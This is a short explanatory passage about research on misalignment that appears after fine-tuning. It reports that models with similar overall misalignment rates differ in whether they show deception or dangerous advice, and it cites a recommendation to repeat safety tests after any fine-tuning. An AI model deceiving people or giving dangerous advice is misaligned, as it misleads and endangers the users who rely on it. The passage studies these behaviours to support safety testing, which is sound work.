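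*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and found that models with almost the same overall rate could differ substantially in which behaviours they showed. A developer who could forecast that 20% of a model's answers would be misaligned would still not know whether to expect deception or dangerous advice.

The evidence does not yet support detailed forecasts for a new behaviour. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even when the data look harmless. These tests can only reveal changes in behaviours that someone has thought to measure, and few developers would think to ask a model trained on bird names how many states the United States has.
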